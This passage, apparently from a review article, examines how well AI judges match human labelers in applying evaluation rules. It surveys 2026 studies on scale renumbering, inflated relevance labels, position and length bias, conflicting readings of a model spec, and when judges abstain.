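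Many labelers may be using AI without permission. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had workers on Mechanical Turk write summaries, then looked for signs of AI use in their keystrokes and text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. That estimate may not apply to rating, where workers have less typing to avoid.

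Labels copied from a chatbot make AI judges seem to agree with people more than they do. Suppose a judge agrees with 70% of the labels that people chose themselves and 95% of those copied from a chatbot. If 30% of the labels are copied, the measured agreement is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 95% = 77.5%. A developer would conclude that the judge applies the guideline much as people do, when part of the agreement would be between two models.

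### Comparisons from 2026

Newer studies have given people and AI judges almost identical instructions, and the results vary with the rule. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert and an AI judge used the same codebook to classify how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. On one category, agreement (kappa) was 0.52 between the judge and the expert and 0.54 between two experts, so the category itself seems to have been hard to apply.

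In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students followed the same procedure as a GPT-4.1 judge and rated 100 answers from "strongly reject" to "strongly endorse". One student gave the same rating as the judge 80% of the time and the other 62%, but the students gave the same rating as each other only 56% of the time. If only one student had rated the answers, the judge would have looked either very good or mediocre, depending on the student.

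In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found larger differences between people and AI judges. They wrote rules against chatbot behavior that encourages attachment, such as flattery or claims to have a human life. Six people and three AI judges used the same rubric text to decide whether 180 answers broke a given rule. The table shows agreement between two people, then each judge's agreement with people.

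| Rule against | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details | 95% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Deliberately human-like speech | 75% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| Flattery | 90% | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| Engagement hooks | 95% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| All nine rules | 86.7% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 71.7% |

Each row for a single rule is based on only 20 answers, so small differences mean little. But on flattery, all three judges were at least 20 points below the people. The rule forbids unsolicited praise, and Huang and colleagues think it is hard to apply because it requires deciding how much praise a message deserves. People seem to share a sense of this that a model doesn't get from the text. A claim to have a body or a daily routine is much easier to recognize from a definition.

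The rule on engagement hooks covers "any tactic that extends the conversation" beyond what the user asked for. In the wider evaluation, GPT-5.4 found violations in 79% of answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49%. A judge that takes "any" literally might count a routine offer of further help, though the researchers didn't check whether this explains the difference. They had also revised the rules until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading, which may have put the other judges at a disadvantage. Still, all three judges ranked the tested chatbots in nearly the same order.

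An AI judge can also give the same label as a person for a different reason. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) used Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had highlighted every passage relevant to a query, and gave models similar instructions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, correctly labeled over 90% of the relevant articles but only 30% of the irrelevant ones that search engines had ranked highest. GPT-4.1 mini correctly labeled nearly 80% of those irrelevant articles but only 61% to 72% of the relevant ones.

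GPT-4.1 mini then highlighted passages in the relevant articles. With one set of examples, people had also marked about 62% of the text it highlighted, and it found about 72% of the text they had marked. It did worse when the useful part was a short passage in a long article. These are small models for 2026, but the method would work with any judge. Asking for the passage behind a label shows whether the judge and the assessor relied on the same evidence.

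AI judges from different companies may also resemble each other more than they resemble people. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave identical criteria to language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and to two classifiers that return probabilities without explaining them. On all seven datasets with graded levels, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. People gave essays by language learners one of the top two levels 36% of the time, while each of the three language models did so at most 4.2% of the time.

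The human raters had worked from each dataset's original instructions, and the judges from the researchers' own version. The raters may have followed conventions that the new text omitted, such as grading learners generously. But this doesn't explain why one of the classifiers matched the essay labels about as often as the raters matched each other. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the judges' criteria to untrained people. If these people were as strict as the judges, the missing conventions would be the likely cause of the judges' strictness; otherwise, the cause would more likely be something the models had learned in training.

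### From a divided pool to a one-sided judge

When people disagree about a vague rule, their labels record the disagreement, but a single AI judge may settle on one reading and apply it almost every time. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found that ChatGPT's labels were more consistent than those of crowd workers or trained annotators on every task tested. ChatGPT was also about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average. Consistency helps when the guideline has a right answer, but when the guideline doesn't settle the question, consistency can turn a mild preference into a strong one.

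Suppose a guideline doesn't say whether a chatbot should give a drug dose for a pet, and two answers are equally good except that one gives the dose and the other gives a warning. Among human labelers, 60% choose the warning and 40% the dose. An AI judge given the same guideline chooses the warning in 95% of such pairs. As in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, a reward model that fits the labels exactly gives the two answers scores that differ by the logarithm of the odds. That gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for the labelers and log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the judge, about seven times as large. The majority choice is the warning in both sets of labels, so a developer who compared only majority choices would see no difference.

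The difference matters when something else favors the dose answer. Suppose that answer is more accurate, and the reward model gives it one extra point for that. The dose answer then wins by 0.59 points with the labelers' gap but loses by 1.94 with the judge's gap. In the second case, a preference for warnings that the guideline never stated outweighs the accuracy it asked for.

How the developer records the judge's choices also affects the gap. Lee and colleagues kept the judge's probabilities instead of just its choice. If a judge gives the warning a probability of 0.6 on every such pair, the gap is 0.41, the same as with the divided labelers. If the developer records only the winner, the warning gets every label, and the gap keeps growing until something else in training stops it. Keeping the probabilities doesn't help when the judge gives its own reading a probability of 0.95.

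Adding judges from other companies may not restore the disagreement either. In the cases where one of Rao and Callison-Burch's classifiers most confidently contradicted the human label, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent. Combining the judges' verdicts was never clearly more accurate than using the best single judge. Huang's judges did differ on engagement hooks, so a developer who switched from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.4 would get a much stricter chatbot from the same written rule.

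## Tests of how AI judges read rules

An AI judge can match a person's label without following the guideline, so researchers test it by changing one thing and having it judge again. Its verdict should stay the same when only the layout or wording changes, but should reflect any change in what the rule requires or what the answer contains. GPT-4 had already failed a test of this kind, when paraphrasing the prompt changed how well its relevance labels matched the assessors' labels.

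### Renumbering the scores

The numbers in a rubric are arbitrary. If 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor, a grader who follows the definitions gives an excellent summary a 1. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether AI judges do this. Seven judges scored outputs from five benchmarks on the usual scale and again on a reversed one, with otherwise identical prompts. The researchers then converted the reversed scores back to the usual scale. On a five-point scale, a reversed score *s* became 6 − *s*.

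AI judges sometimes give different scores even when the prompt hasn't changed. To allow for this, the researchers also ran the usual prompt a second time and calculated

$$\text{loss} = A_{\text{same prompt twice}} - A_{\text{usual and reversed}}$$

where each *A* is the share of outputs that got exactly the same score both times. The table shows the results for five of the judges on a benchmark of summaries.

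| Judge | Same score, same prompt twice | Same score, usual and reversed scale | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.2% | 70.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 3 |

Renumbering reduced consistency in 34 of the 35 pairings of a judge with a benchmark. In the other pairing, GPT-5.4 lost nothing on a benchmark where exactly one of two answers is correct. In 30 pairings, the loss was more than two points, which the researchers treated as large enough to matter in practice. Gemma had the largest loss, 33 points, on a benchmark with a ten-point scale, where a score has more ways to change. A larger model didn't necessarily do better. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 lost more than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

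The loss counts a move from 4 to 5 the same as a move from 1 to 5, so it doesn't show how large the judges' errors were. Kim and colleagues also didn't ask people to grade on the reversed scale, and people would probably make some mistakes too, because a scale on which 1 is best goes against habit. Still, the effect was large enough to change some conclusions. When GPT-4o mini compared chatbots on one benchmark, the two numberings put only about 64% of pairs in the same order.

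The size of the loss also depended on the criterion. Six of the seven judges lost least when checking whether a summary's claims matched the source, and most when scoring its coherence or relevance. GPT-5.4, the exception, lost most on this factual consistency check. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge follows a criterion more faithfully when it can check the answer against something. They present this only as a hypothesis, partly because safety, a fairly explicit criterion, was among the most affected on another benchmark.

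Averaging the scores from the two numberings brought them closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons. But averaging two runs of the same prompt often worked about as well, so it isn't clear how much the reversed scale contributed.

### Grading with less of the rubric

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, reported a more reassuring result. Two of the cheaper current models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort each, producing six sets of answers. All six combinations of model and effort level then graded every set three times. To check that the judges used the scale correctly, Lin also had them grade an empty answer sheet and the official answers. The empty sheet got zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

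The choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges for 0.2%. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same scores. Lin measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the judges. It was 0.913 for the two cheapest judges and 0.813 for the two most expensive.

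For 12 of the questions, Lin then removed parts of the rubric and had the six judges grade the same answers again.

| What the judge had besides the question and answer | Reliability | Change in average score, as a share of full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and score levels | 0.880 | |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 |
| Nothing | 0.628 | +0.074 |

Without the official answer, the judges gave higher scores and agreed less. They could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question they could solve themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the differences between the writers' scores shrank by about two-thirds. Reasoning effort now helped, though it had made almost no difference when the judges had the official answer.

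Removing the written criteria and score levels had no measurable effect. Lin's conclusion that grading needs a rubric holds because Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric. On the essay questions, which had no official answer, the criteria alone made little difference. The judges gave the six writers' essays almost the same scores as one another, whether they had a rubric with 26 levels or no rubric. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Lin had no human graders, so the experiment can't show which.

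Lin's judges could agree closely and still have the weakness that Kim and colleagues found. Lin never changed the numbering, so a habit that all the judges shared, such as treating high numbers as good, would not have lowered their agreement. Most of the exam questions also came with an official answer, and comparing two answers requires less interpretation than deciding what "coherent" means. But a reference text doesn't always protect against the numbering effect. Kim's judges had human-written summaries on one benchmark and a model answer on another, and GPT-4o mini still lost about 25 points on each. A reference summary shows a judge what a good summary looks like, but not what score a different summary should get.

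Rao and Callison-Burch had human labels, and their results suggest that cheap and expensive judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. They repeated their tests with higher reasoning effort and with each company's more expensive model. Neither change altered their main conclusions, and the expensive models mostly made the same errors as the cheaper ones.

### Inflated relevance scores

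Lin's judges became more generous when they had no official answer, and judges of search results usually don't have one. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with human assessors on two collections of short queries and passages. All four were small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far weaker than the best judges of 2026.

| Scale | Judge's label higher than the assessor's | Judge's label lower |
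|---|---|---|
| Four levels of relevance | 45% to 67% | 5% to 12% |
| Relevant or not | 19% to 45% | 2% to 11% |

Most errors on the four-level scale were mild. The models often gave an irrelevant passage one of the middle labels but rarely the top one.

Some of this apparent inflation may come from the original assessors being strict. One of the two collections was the 2019 one that academics later rejudged, and in their pilot they used the top level more freely than the original assessors had. On the four-level scale, the models matched the original labels about as well (kappas of 0.11 to 0.22) as the academics did (0.11 to 0.19). When a small model gives a passage a higher label than the original assessor did, another careful person might do the same.

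AI judges can also inflate scores outside English web search. In *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), four auditors from Brazil's federal audit court judged legal documents for 46 queries. Three AI models gave higher scores than the auditors on average, with kappas between 0.32 and 0.53. The higher scores often made little difference to the ranking of 15 search systems when the measure depended on the order of the results. Rankings were less reliable with precision or recall, which depend on how many relevant documents a system returns. But AI judges aren't always more generous than people. GPT-4 was stricter than the assessors whose instructions it followed, and newer judges gave language learners' essays lower scores than human raters did.

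Yu and colleagues also checked whether the models were less confident when they were wrong, measuring confidence as the probability a model gave its chosen label. On the 2019 collection, Qwen's confidence in its "relevant" labels averaged 97.7% when they were correct and 97.6% when they were wrong. A developer couldn't use these probabilities to find the labels that need checking.

To test for shortcuts, the researchers had another model shorten or expand passages without changing their meaning. All four judges tended to give the shortened versions lower labels. Expanding a passage tended to raise a low label but could reduce a high one, so the judges weren't simply rewarding length. Only an AI model checked that the meaning was unchanged, so some of the shortened passages may have lost a detail that a searcher would want.

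Another experiment separated the words of a query from its meaning. The researchers took passages that both people and models had called irrelevant and added one sentence to the start of each. For the query "do goldfish grow", they tried three different sentences.

| Added sentence | What it offers the searcher | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Orange cyprinids" keep increasing in size throughout their lives | An answer, without the words of the query | Mostly middle labels, rarely the top one |
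| The terms "goldfish" and "grow" are an example of word grouping | The words of the query, without an answer | Higher labels from some models; Qwen mostly stayed at irrelevant |
| "do goldfish grow" | Nothing new | Gemma gave most passages the top label; Mistral and Qwen mostly resisted |

Gemma evidently rewarded a passage more for repeating the words of the query than for answering it. The experiment included no strong judges, but this weakness may be rare among them, since Qwen, the largest of the four models, was much less susceptible to it.

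### Order, length and self-preference in newer judges

Early AI judges often favored whichever answer came first. Results published in late 2026 seem to conflict on whether judges still favor answers because of their position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When required to pick a winner, gpt-oss-120b chose the same position both times, and so changed its verdict, in 24% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no bias toward either position in any of the five 2026 language models it tested.

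The age of the models probably explains much of the difference, since gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 both date from 2025. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 2026, had almost no preference for either position, while Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, strongly favored the second answer. Of the 908 pairs where Haiku's choice depended on the order, it picked the second answer both times in 794 and the first both times in one. How close the answers are also matters, because a judge that has to choose between two summaries it sees no difference between may well choose by position. Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, cancels most of the effect.

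Length is a more persistent problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a bias related to wordiness in all five of the 2026 models. Human labelers also tend to prefer longer answers, so a developer who picks the judge that best matches human labels may select for this bias.

Lin found no preference for length itself. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were about 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, yet the two models' average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 for Sonnet and 0.868 for Luna. Longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, but they also tended to cover more of the required points. The judges could see from the official answer which points were required, so they had less reason to treat length as a sign of quality.

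Detail can mislead an AI judge even when two answers are equally long. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges and people the same rubric for comparing answers about images. In one example, a user asks for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer says that the name isn't visible. The other gives a name and falsely claims that it is inscribed on the bench. People chose the first answer and the AI judge chose the second, although the same model correctly said that the name wasn't visible when the researchers asked it directly.

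On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people 59 percentage points less often when they preferred the less informative answer than when they preferred the more informative one. The gap was still about 45 points after the researchers made the answers equally long. The rubric may be part of the problem, because prompts of this kind typically list accuracy alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail without ranking them. People treated a false detail as disqualifying, while the judge seems to have weighed it against the other qualities. The researchers improved the judge's accuracy by up to 9.8% by having it first correct the mistakes in both answers and then compare each with the corrected version, which served much like the official answers in Lin's experiment. GPT-4o is an old model, so a current judge may do better.

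The evidence on whether AI judges favor their own answers is mixed. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had nine models judge short answers to medical questions. Five of the nine had also written the answers. Four of these five marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. But this comparison doesn't account for general leniency, so a judge that marks everyone's answers generously would also appear to favor its own.

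Lin's results can be checked for judges favoring their own family, because both families of judges graded both families' answers. Luna's judges gave Luna's answers an average of 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886. Sonnet's judges gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864. Neither family's judges noticeably favored their own family's answers, at least with official answers mostly available.

### One rule, two readings

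Most of the tests described so far had a right answer, or at least a person's label to compare with. But when a guideline has a gap or conflict, more than one label may be defensible. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in OpenAI's Model Spec. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each put two reasonable values in conflict. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers had twelve models answer the requests, then looked for the requests on which the answers differed most.

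Three judges then received the whole Model Spec and decided whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48% of the 5,000 answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 37% and o3 in 36%. Any two of the judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Agreement among all three was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. The researchers read the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the text, not from oversights.

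In one case, a parent who wants to homeschool their children asks a chatbot for a science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change but still prepares the children for college. The chatbot provides a detailed outline of other scientific subjects. Under the Model Spec, answers should be factually accurate and based on reliable evidence, and the two judges that the researchers quote disagreed about whether this answer met that standard.

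o3 applied the rule to what the answer stated. The topics in the outline were ordinary science, and nothing in it was false. The request was also permissible, and the answer gently mentioned the value of a well-rounded education. On this reading, the answer complies.

Claude 4 Sonnet also applied the rule to what the answer left out, and on that reading the answer breaks the rule. Evolution and climate change are well-established science, and a curriculum that omits them on purpose gives students an unreliable picture of the subject. One could add that the parent asked for preparation for college, where students will need both topics.

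The judges agreed about the science and about what the answer contained, but disagreed about whether an omission can be inaccurate, which the rule doesn't settle. OpenAI could add a sentence allowing a chatbot to omit a topic at the user's request if it makes clear that something important is missing. Even then, the judges might disagree about this answer, which told the parent that "you may choose to omit certain theories". Without a clarification, a chatbot trained on o3's labels would learn to write such curricula, and one trained on Claude's would learn to object to them. A developer using either judge would see consistent labels and might not notice that the judge had made a policy decision.

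A developer can't fix this by treating one judge as stricter than the other. When a user asked how a bank decides whom to lend to, the chatbot gave a simplified example. In this case o3 was stricter, objecting that the answer didn't include a disclaimer about financial advice. Claude accepted the answer because it was educational and revealed no bank's actual method.

Disagreement among chatbots can also help locate problems in a guideline. Where the answers of five OpenAI models differed most, the judges, by majority vote, found all five noncompliant with the Model Spec in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where the answers differed least. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the spec contradicts itself in places, because varied answers should include at least one that complies. Some of these requests may also have been too hard for the models.

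### Telling the judge how to read

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues borrowed some of the methods courts use to deal with unclear laws. They turned principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 56 rules and had five open models decide whether answers in real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including one requiring an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

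The researchers also wrote 12 instructions for reading a rule, based on principles that court judges use. A narrow reading stays close to the words, and a broad one follows the rule's purpose. Suppose a rule forbids harm to people and a chatbot suggests an ibuprofen dose for a limping dog. A narrow reading doesn't cover the dog, but a broad one might, if the rule is meant to prevent injuries from bad advice. When the two readings led to opposite verdicts, AI judges given no instruction leaned toward the broad one on average. The tendency varied by rule, and most of the AI judges read a rule against toxicity, racism and other harm narrowly.

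On the five rules that divided the judges most, telling them which way of reading to use usually brought their verdicts closer together. How much this helped depended on the rule, and some instructions didn't help.

He and colleagues then had a model rewrite five other rules. They measured disagreement by entropy, which here is 0 when all verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly.

| Original rule: the response must... | Rewritten rule: the response must... | Disagreement before and after |
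|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265, 0.027 |
| "respect everyone's privacy" and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345, 0.096 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413, 0.033 |

The first rule shows why a small edit can help so much. Taken literally, the original requires a bread recipe to include a statement against torture, so a judge has to decide whether the rule is meant to apply to recipes. The rewritten version avoids this question because a bread recipe doesn't promote torture.

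The edit also changes what the rule requires. A neutral answer to a question about medieval punishments could satisfy the new version but arguably break the old one, which required opposition. Seven people compared the rewritten rules with the originals, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for the versions in the table. But the researchers acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its writers wanted. For example, judges will agree on a rule that almost every answer satisfies. The test of the rewritten rules also used only one model, with the 12 reading instructions, so different models might still disagree about the rules.

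### When a judge can decline to decide

A labeler who didn't understand a rule could sometimes ask its authors about it in a chat room. None of these experiments let an AI judge do that, but several let it avoid a firm verdict. Zhang's judges could label an answer's compliance "ambiguous", and Rao and Callison-Burch's could say they were unable to assess it. Only Zhang's option was mainly for doubts about the rule. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet chose "ambiguous" because it couldn't determine whether a disclaimer made a sensitive answer safe enough. Zhang and colleagues combined "ambiguous" with "non-compliant" in most of their analysis, so their main figures don't show how often the judges chose "ambiguous".

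Philipp and colleagues made the most direct comparison between people and AI judges. Ten physicians and nine AI judges used the same medical criteria to mark answers as correct or incorrect, abstaining if they lacked the expertise to judge confidently. Every AI judge assessed all 19,000 answers, and most of the physicians assessed about a quarter of them.

| Who judged | Abstained on the easiest questions | Abstained on the hardest questions |
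|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.5% |

A physician who abstained at the median rate would have declined to judge about 110 of the 800 answers to the hardest questions, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini gave a firm verdict on every one. These two were also the most accurate AI judges, but on 200 questions that all ten physicians had judged, Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority about 12% of the time. The two smallest models abstained most often, but one of them, Qwen, did not abstain more often on hard questions.

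The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI judges. The physicians had also rated how hard the questions were, and a physician who doesn't know a field will tend both to rate its questions as hard and to abstain. The phrase "lacked the specific medical expertise" fits a neurologist facing a question about skin disease better than it fits a language model. Even the physicians applied it differently from one another, with the middle half of them abstaining on between 7% and 41% of the hardest questions. The AI judges all ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and more reasoning might have made them more cautious.

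A developer could instead ignore the judge's own choice and send its least confident verdicts to another model or a person. This wouldn't work with the small models that Yu and colleagues tested. In about three-quarters of the cases where those models contradicted themselves after two passages were swapped, they were more than 95% confident both times. The two classifiers that Rao and Callison-Burch tested were more useful, because on most of the graded datasets they were less confident when they were wrong. But passing their doubtful verdicts to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the most favorable cutoff. The language models were mostly wrong on the same items. A person might have been right on more of them, though the experiment didn't test this.

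Having several AI judges apply the same rule and then reading the cases where they disagree may be the closest substitute for a labeler asking what a rule means. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for finding terms that need a definition or an example, and He and colleagues used such disagreements to choose which rules to rewrite. The method doesn't require any judge to recognize its own uncertainty, and someone who knows the rule's purpose can then decide how to word it. But if all the judges misread a rule in the same way, they won't disagree, and the method will miss the problem.
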